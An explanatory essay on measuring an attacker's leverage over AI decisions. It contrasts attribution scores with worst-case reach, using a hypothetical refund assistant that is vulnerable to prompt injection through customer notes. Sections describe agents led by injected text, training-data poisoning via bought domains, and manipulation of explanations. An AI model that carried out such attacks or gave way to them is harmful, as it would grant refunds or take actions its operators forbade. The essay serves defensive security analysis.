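# Measuring how far an attacker can move an AI system's decisions

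## How much an input matters and how far an attacker can push it

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions, such as whether to refund a purchase, whom to lend money to, or which document answers a question. Such a system draws on several inputs, some of which come from people who would gain from a different decision. *Dependence* is how much the decision ordinarily changes with an input. Researchers in explainable AI estimate it with attribution scores, such as the Shapley value, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. *Leverage* is the largest change an attacker can cause through the inputs they can alter. Decades ago, statisticians asked a very similar question, how badly a few corrupted observations can distort an estimate, and built tools such as the breakdown point and the gross-error sensitivity to answer it. An input can have high dependence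 and no leverage, or the reverse, so a security team that ranks inputs by dependence may protect the wrong inputs.

A hypothetical online clothes shop runs a refund assistant on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer requests in ordinary words. For each request, the assistant reads an order record and a note. The record comes from the shop's database and contains the item, price and delivery date, which the customer cannot alter. The note is whatever the customer types into a free-text box. Shop policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, so the decision depends almost entirely on the delivery date. Most notes read "too small" or "changed my mind" and don't affect the decision. But the customer can type anything, including text that imitates an instruction from the shop, an attack that security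 researchers call prompt injection.

Real systems come close to this. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent five widely used models 100 scripts across ten customer-service settings, in which a customer tries to win a concession that policy forbids. The models gave way most easily in airline support, although the attacker worked through the same input, the conversation, in every setting. Zhang scored only each model's first reply and gave the models no tools, so the results count promises of a concession, not payments.

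### Dependence and leverage in numbers

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the inputs in one case and $s(x)$ for the score on which the decision rests. With a language model, $s(x)$ can be the probability that the model answers "refund". The assistant pays when the score reaches a threshold $t$. The dependence of the score on input $i$ is the average change when an ordinary value $u$ takes the place of the actual one:

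$$D_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P_i}\,\bigl|\,s(x) - s(x_{i \leftarrow u})\,\bigr|$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of values that the input takes in normal use, and $x_{i \leftarrow u}$ is the same case with $u$ in position $i$.

The random swap matters because it can separate the effects of correlated inputs. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a moving company whose hiring system sees both gender and the ability to lift weights. The two correlate with each other and with the outcome. Suppose that replacing every woman's gender with a random value doesn't change the number of women approved, but replacing their lifting ability with a random value raises it. This shows that the system is using lifting ability, which correlations alone could not show because both inputs correlate with the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision,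 the analyst can use the decision itself instead of the score. Dependence is then the probability that the swap changes the decision, which Datta and colleagues call the probability that the input is pivotal.

Leverage has the same form, with a maximum where dependence has an average:

$$L_i(x) = \max_{v \in R_i(x)} \bigl|\,s(x) - s(x_{i \leftarrow v})\,\bigr|$$

The attacker's *reach* $R_i(x)$ is the set of values the attacker can put in position $i$. If this set is empty, leverage is zero.

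Computer security has an older, related measure called contamination, which Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. Contamination is the right measure for some purposes, but it fits the refund case badly. It can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no decision, however much money a wrong decision costs. Leverage instead measures how far the decision moves.

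The numbers in this example are invented. A customer wants £180 back for a jacket that arrived 45 days ago, and the threshold for a refund is a score of 0.50. With an ordinary note, the assistant gives 0.90 to orders inside the 30-day window and 0.10 to orders outside it, so this request scores 0.10 and fails. In the shop's normal traffic, 70% of requests fall inside the window. Swapping in a random ordinary record moves the score by 0.80 with probability 0.70, so the dependence on the record is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Of ordinary notes, 95% leave the score unchanged and 5% mention a fault in the garment, which raises it by 0.10, so the dependence on the note is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Suppose that the most effective text that fits in the note box raises the score to 0.85.

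| | Order record | Customer's note |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score with an ordinary value | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| Chance that an ordinary value changes the decision | 0.70 | 0 |
| Largest change in score within the customer's reach | 0 | 0.75 |
| Can the customer reverse the refusal through it? | No | Yes |

By dependence the record matters 112 times as much as the note. If one looks at the decision and ignores the score, the note does not matter at all, since no ordinary note in this case brings the score to 0.50. Yet the note is the only way in. (In a real system nobody can try every text, so a search for the worst note yields a lower bound on leverage and not its value.)

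### When leverage exceeds dependence, and when it does not

For one input in one case, if every ordinary value lies within the attacker's reach, then

$$D_i(x) \le L_i(x).$$

This holds because the attacker could choose any change that enters the average, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The note meets the condition because a customer who can type anything can type an ordinary note.

Low dependence, however, does not guarantee low leverage. Dependence can be exactly zero while leverage is as large as the scale of the score allows, because a text that no honest customer has ever written has probability zero under $P_i$ and adds nothing to dependence, however far it moves the score. Low dependence does limit how many ordinary values have a large effect. By Markov's inequality, the share of ordinary values that move the score by $a$ or more is at most $D_i(x)/a$. This request needs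 another 0.40 to succeed, so at most 0.005/0.40, or 1.25%, of ordinary notes could reverse the refusal. That bound is useful for accidents, but it does not apply to an attacker, who does not draw notes at random from the shop's normal traffic.

Some machine learning researchers prefer the average to the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) distinguishes whether any perturbation causes an error from how likely a random one is to do so, and argues that training against the worst case makes models overcompensate for rare events. It proposes tolerating errors on a small share of perturbations. This seems right for random sensor noise. A customer trying to get £180, however, chooses the text that does the most harm, and can reuse it or pass it on once it works.

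Experiments on AI agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) show the same gap. *CausalArmor* (2026) scores each piece of text in the model's context by how much the log-probability of an action drops when that text is removed. In ordinary runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, the user's request had the highest score for privileged actions. Under attack, the request's score collapsed and a single piece of untrusted text dominated instead. Scores from ordinary runs would therefore have ranked untrusted text low. *CausalArmor* accordingly uses the score as a guardrail while the agent runs, rather than to forecast which inputs an attacker could exploit.

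The inequality can fail when the attacker's reach is restricted. The order record, for example, has a dependence of 0.56 but a leverage of zero. The inequality can also fail for the note. Suppose the shop replaces the text box with a menu of four reasons and accepts "faulty" only with a photograph of the fault, which a customer with a sound jacket cannot supply. The only reason that moves the score is then out of the attacker's reach, so leverage through the note drops to zero. Dependence stays at 0.005 because honest customers still report faults.

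A feature's importance to a decision can be a poor guide to how far someone can move the decision by changing that feature, as research on consumer credit shows. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) studied the letters in which American lenders list the main reasons for a refusal, often chosen with the attribution methods SHAP and LIME. The same mathematics applies to a loan applicant as to an attacker, because each can change a feature only to certain values, and some features, such as the applicant's age, can't be changed at all. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, with a logistic regression model, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations included no feature that could reverse the refusal if the applicant changed it alone.

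Those percentages make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. In the same experiment, 22.2% of refused applicants had no way to reverse the decision, and another 36.8% had to change two or more features together, so no single change would have worked for 59%. One change was enough for the other 41.0%. SHAP identified such a change for 22.7% of all refused applicants, a little over half of those it could have helped, and LIME did so for 7.3%. When Cheon and colleagues removed the features that nobody can change, SHAP's figure rose only to 29.7%. Ranking inputs by leverage therefore requires trying the reachable values, not just removing the unreachable inputs from an importance ranking.

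Cheon and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the share of its reachable values that lead to approval. In their illustration, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor gets approval after cutting the loans to two or to none, but not to one. The number of loans scores 2/3, the guarantor 1, and age 0. This score suits an applicant who has to act on vague advice. An attacker who can test values needs only one that works, so the number of loans and the guarantor give the attacker equal leverage over the decision.

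Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a related bound for a population of cases rather than a single case. The average success rate of a set of attacks is at most the share of cases in which some input within a fixed distance of the original changes the decision. The proof assumes that every attack stays within that distance and that the system makes no bad decisions on clean inputs. If it does make some, their rate is added to the bound. Prompt injection breaks the distance assumption because an attacker who can paste in a paragraph isn't limited to altering a few characters. The bound therefore doesn't cover such attacks, and Maloyan offers only a curve fitted to data for them.

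### What to write down before measuring

A leverage figure therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker can do, which security researchers call a threat model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) ties each verdict on a defence to a stated point in the threat model, and a defence that is secure at one point may leak at another. The threat model also needs to cover what the attacker can see. For example, one attacker in that paper also observes when each step of the agent happens, as someone could by timing the agent's replies.

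Language models produce probabilities, and a fixed rule turns these into a decision, for instance by taking the most probable answer. Maloyan distinguishes the probabilities from the decision. Anyone measuring an attacker's influence should state the rule, because the same model can decide differently under another one, and should also state the point in the system where the decision counts. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an adversary who "controls content, not code" and whose goals include getting a refund sent to an account the adversary chooses. The model may propose that payment, but ordinary software can still check the proposal against policy before any money moves, so an attacker may strongly influence the proposal without being able to affect the payment.

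The *decision margin* is how far the score must move before the decision changes. For the late jacket it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Another late request might score 0.48, with a margin of 0.02, so an honest remark about a loose seam, worth 0.10, would change the decision. The margin should be compared with the largest change *towards* the threshold, because a note that lowers the score from 0.10 to zero does not bring a refund any closer.

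**The channels and who can write to them.** Suppose the shop extends its assistant. The model's prompt, the text it receives for each request, now begins with standing instructions from the shop, called the system prompt. Before answering, the assistant searches a store of help pages and product reviews and adds the best matches to the prompt, which is called retrieval. It can also make a tool call, in which the model writes a request to another program, here the courier's tracking service, and receives the reply as more text. The shop also occasionally adjusts the model on past cases and the decisions its staff made in them. These cases are training data, the examples from which a model learns its behaviour.

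The model receives all the text that arrives at request time as one sequence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of AI systems to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Because the model's context does not reliably keep the channels apart, the people who built the system have to list them.

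That list of names and permissions is safer to use than labels such as "trusted". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts an agent's inputs into trusted prompts from the developer and the user, untrusted observations from tools, and data from the supply chain. This works when the user is the person to protect, as in *AgentSecBench* (2026), where the user's request is benign and the attacker can write or influence retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot edit the system prompt, the defence code or the scoring code. In the refund case, the user is the attacker, so the channel labelled as trusted is the dangerous one.

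| Channel | Who can write to it | What an outsider can do | Unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Shop staff | Nothing | None |
| Customer's note | The customer | Replace the whole text | Attempts |
| Retrieved passages | Staff; anyone who posts a review | Add reviews; edit or delete their own | Passages |
| Tool text | The courier | Edit its own status messages | Messages |
| Training examples | Staff; past customers, through their notes | Add examples | Examples |

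Permissions to add, delete, replace and edit inputs are not interchangeable, but having one can give an attacker another. If the assistant always reads the five best-matching passages, an attacker who adds a passage that ranks among the five also removes one. An attacker can also gain a permission that nobody granted. Vassilev and colleagues describe training sets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content they serve, even though the dataset's owner may think of the dataset as closed.

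The *budget* is how much of the reach the attacker may use, and the unit used to measure it can change the conclusion. Maloyan lists the number of queries, computing power and time among the limits to state. The number of attempts matters because a language model that samples its answers may refuse a text once and accept it later. If a note succeeds one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, a customer who may try twenty times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%. For training data, a small percentage can be a large amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. A budget of 0.1% would then be 11 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

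With the unit fixed, let $R_b(x)$ be the set of changes the attacker can make to case $x$ with budget $b$, across all channels. A larger budget never removes options, so leverage never falls as $b$ increases. The *minimum flip budget* is the smallest $b$ at which some change in $R_b(x)$ reverses the decision, which is when leverage towards the threshold first covers the margin. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the definition also needs a success rate, such as half of all runs.

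Counting across all channels matters because small pushes can add up. Suppose a planted review raises the jacket's score by 0.25 and a doctored tracking message raises it by 0.20. Neither is enough to overcome the margin of 0.40, but if the effects add, together they raise the score by 0.45. Someone who tested each channel alone would have reported that both were safe. Similarly, for the credit applicants who had to change two features at once, neither change was enough by itself. The late jacket's minimum flip budget is one text through the note and infinite through the order record, where no budget is enough.

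## Measuring dependence with attribution scores

The dependence figures for the refund assistant came from replacing one input with ordinary values. Most published attribution scores instead compare the actual case with one where an input is absent. These scores differ in what replaces the absent input and in which other inputs are present. Either choice can reduce a large score to zero even though the model hasn't changed.

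### Leave-one-out

The simplest score is the leave-one-out difference,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i(x) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the case without input $i$. All the other inputs keep their actual values. For the refund assistant, an analyst deletes the note, runs the model again and subtracts.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) judges faster methods against leave-one-out, because leave-one-out depends only on what a model computes, not on how. In the paper's example, a program multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Leave-one-out sets one number at a time to zero, which removes the whole 24, so each number scores 24. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a faster method, passes shares of the output back through each step of the calculation. It gives 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6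 and 6 if it starts with the last two.

Leave-one-out needs one extra run per input, which is a lot for a prompt of many thousands of tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that far fewer runs can be enough. Its algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, however long the prompt is. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", meaning roughly that the higher-order effects of removing tokens fade quickly. Measurements on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this assumption.

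Sampling also makes a language model's answers vary by chance, even when the prompt stays the same. To account for this, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect many answers to the original prompt and many to a version with one token swapped for a close neighbour in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They then test whether the two sets differ by more than repeated answers to the same prompt do.

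### Redundant inputs and Shapley values

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how long the returns window is, and the assistant retrieves two help pages that both say 30 days. Either page is enough for a correct answer. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Then $v$ is 0 with neither page and 1 with one page or both. Removing one page leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each page 0, although the answer depends entirely on the two together.

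The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players, avoids this result:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. The bracket is what input $i$ adds when the inputs in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs come before $i$ when all $n$ inputs arrive in random order, so the Shapley value is an input's average contribution over every order of arrival. With two help pages, the page that arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each page comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2.

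In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the conditions that only this formula meets. The values must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must get equal values, and an input that never makes a difference must get zero. The formula must also be linear, so that adding two scores adds their Shapley values. The same reasoning covers any number of copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, while an equal split gives each 14/3.

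In real documents, a figure from a chart often reappears in the text or the summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested four models on questions whose answer had such a copy. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked the annotated source, but became wrong when they masked every copy they had found. Masking one copy shows whether that copy is necessary, and masking them all shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test identifies which copy the model used. A copy can also be in the model's memory, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that existing methods fail when the context overlaps with what the model learned in training.

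Shapley values can be identical in two cases where an attacker's leverage differs. Suppose the answer in the example instead needs both pages, because one gives the number of days and the other says when the count starts. Each page's Shapley value is still 1/2, but its leave-one-out score is now 1. An attacker who can delete pages must delete both in the original example but only one in the new version, so the minimum flip budget falls from 2 to 1. Leave-one-out does distinguish the two cases, but a score of zero only rules out changing the answer by deleting that one page while the other stays in place. Neither score covers an attacker who edits a page to say 90 days.

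Shapley values can closely match dependence, as they do for the late jacket. Suppose that random ordinary values replace absent inputs, and that a note about a fault adds 0.10 to the score whatever the order record contains. The expected score without either actual input is 0.665, and the actual score is 0.10, a difference of −0.565. The order record's Shapley value is −0.56 and the note's is −0.005. The minus signs mean that the inputs lowered the score, and the sizes are exactly the dependence figures found earlier.

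An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. The usual remedy is to average over randomly sampled orders, and quadrupling the number of orders halves the typical error. Retrieved text adds a further difficulty, because documents found for the same question tend to overlap. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values over retrieved documents and acknowledges that its calculation treats them as independent despite this overlap.

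### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient $\partial s/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score $s$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every input. Words are not numbers, so for text the analyst differentiates with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens, and then combines each token's derivatives into a single number.

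The low cost comes with a serious limitation. Sarpong and Commey take the function $s(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. At $x = 1$ the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.034, so an input that produced nearly the whole score looks irrelevant. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

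$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, this gives 0.993. In general, the values for all the inputs add up to $s(x) - s(x')$. The path passes only through mixtures of the baseline and the actual input, but a customer who can replace the whole note has many more options.

### Context attribution for language models

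*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each part of a language model's context contributed to a given answer. It first splits the context into pieces, usually sentences. It then repeatedly removes a random set of sentences, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go, and records the probability that the model would still produce its original answer. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of that answer from which sentences were present. The weight on each sentence is its attribution score. The fit uses LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero. This reduces the number of runs needed, because an answer often depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

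Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the method with leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and the model's attention weights on two models and three benchmarks. With 32 removals, the method predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as any of them. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

A linear model can go wrong when sentences interact, as Liaw and colleagues point out. For the two help pages that each suffice, an ordinary linear fit to the four possible cases gives each page a weight of 1/2, like the Shapley value, but predicts 0.25 with no pages, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Every prediction is off by 0.25, and a probability can't be 1.25. Fitting log-odds keeps the predictions between 0 and 1 but doesn't remove the interaction. An analyst can check for such errors by testing the fitted model on removals that weren't used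 to fit it.

| Score | What it averages over | What it holds fixed | Cost for $n$ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Nothing | All other inputs | $n$ extra runs |
| Shapley value | All orders of arrival | The rule for filling in absent inputs | $2^n$ subsets, or a sample of orders |
| Gradient | Nothing | All other inputs | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from the baseline | The baseline and the path | Typically 20 to 300 passes each way |
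| ContextCite | Random sets of sentences | The question and the original answer | 32 to 256 runs in the published tests |

### Where attribution works well

Attribution is most useful after a decision, when someone wants to know what produced it. Suppose the late customer has sent the note that raises the score to 0.85, and the shop is investigating the refund. When the investigator replaces that note with ordinary ones, the score averages 0.105, so the note accounts for 0.745 of the 0.85. The investigator doesn't have to search through everything a customer might type, because the harmful note is already in the record.

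Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this use on handwritten prompt injections and on ones produced by automated optimisation. For both, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *CausalArmor* relies on the same effect to flag untrusted text that dominates an agent's action.

Attribution also helps with ordinary mistakes. If a model misreads a sentence, attribution can find that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence may find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top-ranked sources for its own answers and asked whether the answers followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the whole context. Rauba and colleagues show a legal query in which the model's advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. A developer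 would want to know about that sensitivity even if no one could exploit it.

Tracing gets harder when an attacker plants copies. If any one of $k$ identical passages is enough to produce the bad answer, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$ and a leave-one-out score of zero. An investigator should therefore remove near-duplicates as a group. When Yuan and colleagues masked groups of copies that software had found, they closed 78% of the gap between masking one source and masking every annotated copy.

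### How far to trust the numbers

An attribution score depends on the baseline it is measured from. Sarpong and Commey give the example $s(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients give each input 1/2 when the baseline is (0, 0), but give the first input 0 and the second 1 when the baseline is (1, 0). Both answers are correct because they explain different changes. In the refund case, the order record scores −0.80 against a typical order inside the 30-day window and zero against another late order. A report that the record "contributed −0.80" is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline.

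Correlated inputs raise a similar problem for Shapley values. An analyst can fill in an absent input independently of the others, which may create cases that never occur, or draw it from cases with similar values for the remaining inputs. The two methods can give very different Shapley values. Filling in the input independently is usually better for finding out how the model uses it, as in the moving-company example.

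**Disagreement between methods.** Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. A gradient and a Shapley value, for example, are different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to rank inputs the same way. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same pieces and use the same baseline, and that neither uses too few samples. However, someone who has to pick one ranking of inputs to protect must still decide, on other grounds, which quantity matters.

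**Deliberate manipulation.** In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images so that the explanation matched a target of their choice. In one case, they made the explanation map for a picture of a dog match that of a picture of a cat. Their algorithm searches for a small change to the image that brings the explanation close to the target, and it penalizes any change in the network's output. They ran it on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including gradients and integrated gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

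The reason is geometric. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. They therefore recommend computing explanations on a smoothed copy of the network. This made manipulation considerably harder, though an attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the copy too.

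In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of this kind measure the weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method. In their experiments, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and an explanation ought to change when the prediction does. They propose comparing explanations only between inputs with similar outputs. This criticism is fair for tests that simply add noise, but it hardly applies to Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept the outputs nearly constant. It also matters less to a security team, which is misled whether the weakness is in the network or the attribution method. The result doesn't carry over directly to notes and web pages, because the experiments used images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts in a way that text can't.

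The owner of a model can also manipulate its explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that this is possible because real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the model's gradients in directions that lead away from that part can take any value without affecting its outputs on real data. An auditor who depends on a vendor's explanations should therefore test the model's decisions directly.

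### Importance scores built from adversarial examples

The scores so far average over removals or follow a path, and none is based on a search for changes that reverse the decision. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, start from those changes. They list every minimal set of features that can reverse the decision when only those features change. For each such set $Y$, they compute $w_Y$, the number of adversarial examples, which are altered cases that change exactly the features in $Y$ and get a different decision. Holding any one feature in $Y$ fixed blocks all of these examples. A feature is important if fixing it blocks many adversarial examples that other fixed features have not already blocked.

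Applying the Shapley formula to this count gives a simple result. If there are $m$ such sets, the score of feature $j$ is

$$F_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{Y \ni j} \frac{w_Y}{|Y|},$$

so each set divides its adversarial examples equally among its members. In the example that Huang and colleagues work through, there are three features and no single change reverses the decision. Changing features 1 and 2 together does so in one way, features 1 and 3 in four ways, and features 2 and 3 in two ways. Feature 1 scores (1/2 + 4/2)/3 = 5/6, feature 2 scores (1/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1/2, and feature 3 scores (4/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1.

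These scores give a feature zero only if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of features that reverse the decision. SHAP, the widely used Shapley method, lacks this guarantee and can give almost no weight to a feature that is decisive only in combination with others. In one case from a dataset on reoffending, SHAP scored marital status and whether the crime was against a person at nearly zero, while the new scores for both were clearly higher.

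The scores still do not measure leverage, because they count every possible change and not just those an attacker can make. Suppose an attacker can alter features 1 and 2 but not feature 3. Feature 3 has the highest score, but the attacker can flip the decision by changing features 1 and 2 together. Huang and colleagues suggest limiting the calculation to part of the feature space to save time. An analyst could limit it to the changes the attacker can make, and in the example features 1 and 2 would then score 1/2 each and feature 3 would score zero. The scores also give more weight to sets with many successful changes, although an attacker needs only one. The responsiveness scores of Cheon and colleagues have the same problem. The list of sets is more useful here than the scores, because the size of the smallest set is the minimum flip budget, counted in features, which is 2 in the example.

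Making the list can take a long time, because the number of sets may grow exponentially with the number of features. The calculation was fast for single decision trees, but for a boosted-tree model of vehicle types, which combines many trees, it took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP. Huang and colleagues also estimated the counts in their experiments from 5,000 random samples per set, which can miss a rare adversarial example.

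## Measuring leverage with tools from robust statistics

Leverage depends on the worst change an attacker can make, and robust statistics, the field that measures the worst effects of bad data, dates from the 1960s. Its founders had mistakes in mind rather than attackers. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, puts the share of gross errors in routine scientific data at 1% to 10%. But nobody knows in advance what form a mistake will take, so statisticians planned for the most damaging one, and the same mathematics applies to someone who chooses the bad data on purpose. (They also use "leverage" in a narrower sense, for observations whose explanatory variables lie far from the rest and which can therefore pull strongly on a regression line.)

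A small dataset from 1905 shows how far one wrong value can move a mean. It records how much longer each of ten patients slept with one drug than with another. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) lists the differences, in hours, as 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. If a clerk had typed 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would have been 5.72, but the median would still have been 1.30.

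### The influence function

Suppose the data follow a distribution $F$, and $T(F)$ is the estimate they produce. Now mix in a small share $t$ of extra data, all at a single value $x$. The *influence function* is the change in the estimate divided by that share, as the share shrinks to zero:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\bigl((1-t)F + t\,\Delta_x\bigr) - T(F)}{t}$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the distribution with all its weight on $x$. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Each observation in a sample of $n$ has weight $1/n$, so an observation at $x$ moves the estimate by roughly $\mathrm{IF}(x)/n$.

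For standard normal data, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, mixing in a share $t$ of observations at $x$ moves the mean to $tx$, so the influence function of the mean is $x$. If the added observations lie to the right of the median, the median must move right past about $t/2$ of the original data to leave half of all the data on each side. The normal density at zero is 0.399, so the median moves a distance of about $t/(2 \times 0.399)$, or $1.253t$. Its influence function is therefore +1.253 for any positive $x$, whether 3 or 3 million, and −1.253 for any negative $x$.

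Two numbers summarise the shape of this function:

$$\gamma^* = \sup_x |\mathrm{IF}(x)|, \qquad \lambda^* = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|\mathrm{IF}(y) - \mathrm{IF}(x)|}{|y - x|}$$

The first, the *gross-error sensitivity*, is the largest influence that any added point can have. It is infinite for the mean and 1.253 for the median. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives a theorem by Hampel showing that no estimator in a broad class that includes the mean has a lower gross-error sensitivity than the median on data of this shape.

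The second, the *local-shift sensitivity*, measures the effect of moving an observation slightly, as rounding does. Here the order reverses. The mean's sensitivity is 1, but the median's is infinite because its influence jumps from −1.253 to +1.253 at zero. In a sample of 101 observations, nudging the middle one moves the median by the full size of the nudge and the mean by 1/101 of it. So which estimator is safer depends on whether an attacker can replace a value or only nudge it.

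The same function also gives an attribution score, because its value at an observation in the data, divided by the sample size, estimates how much that observation contributed. For the patient with 4.6 extra hours, the influence on the mean is 4.6 − 1.58 = 3.02, so the estimated contribution is about 0.30. Removing the patient lowers the mean by 0.34. For large samples, the sampling variance is approximately the average squared influence divided by the sample size, $\frac{1}{n}\int \mathrm{IF}(x)^2\,dF(x)$.

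| Standard normal data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of an observation at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.253 |
| Average size of the influence | 0.798 | 1.253 |
| Average squared influence | 1 | 1.571 |
| Gross-error sensitivity | Infinite | 1.253 |
| Local-shift sensitivity | 1 | Infinite |
| Breakdown point | 0 | 1/2 |

The median's larger variance means that it needs about 57% more data than the mean for the same precision. An ordinary observation also matters more to the median on average. Ranking the two estimators by average influence would therefore make the median look more exposed, although a single bad value can move the mean without limit and can hardly move the median. Dependence and leverage again differ, though here both come from one function.

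The influence function also shows which values an attacker should plant. The further a planted value is from the rest of the data, the more it moves the mean. Other estimators reject distant values, so for them the most damaging value is a plausible one. Hampel describes an estimator called 25A that measures distance from the centre of the data in units of the median deviation, which is the median distance of the observations from their median. An observation's influence rises until it is 2.5 units out, stays level up to 4.5, then falls to zero at 9.5. An attacker who knows this will plant values between 2.5 and 4.5 units out. A test that used only values beyond 9.5 units would find no effect and miss the attack.

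### The breakdown point

The influence function describes a vanishingly small share of bad data. The *breakdown point* describes the other extreme, the smallest share that can move the estimate without limit. Let $H$ be any distribution of bad data. The asymptotic version, for an unlimited amount of data, is

$$\varepsilon^*(T, F) = \inf\Bigl\{\varepsilon : \sup_H \bigl|T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H\bigr) - T(F)\bigr| = \infty\Bigr\}.$$

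For an actual sample $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ observations, David Donoho and Peter Huber proposed a simpler definition in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, restate. Replace $k$ observations with anything at all, call the result $\mathbf{x}'$, and find the smallest $k$ that removes every limit on the estimate:

$$\varepsilon^*_n(T, \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\min\Bigl\{k : \sup_{\mathbf{x}'} |T(\mathbf{x}') - T(\mathbf{x})| = \infty\Bigr\}$$

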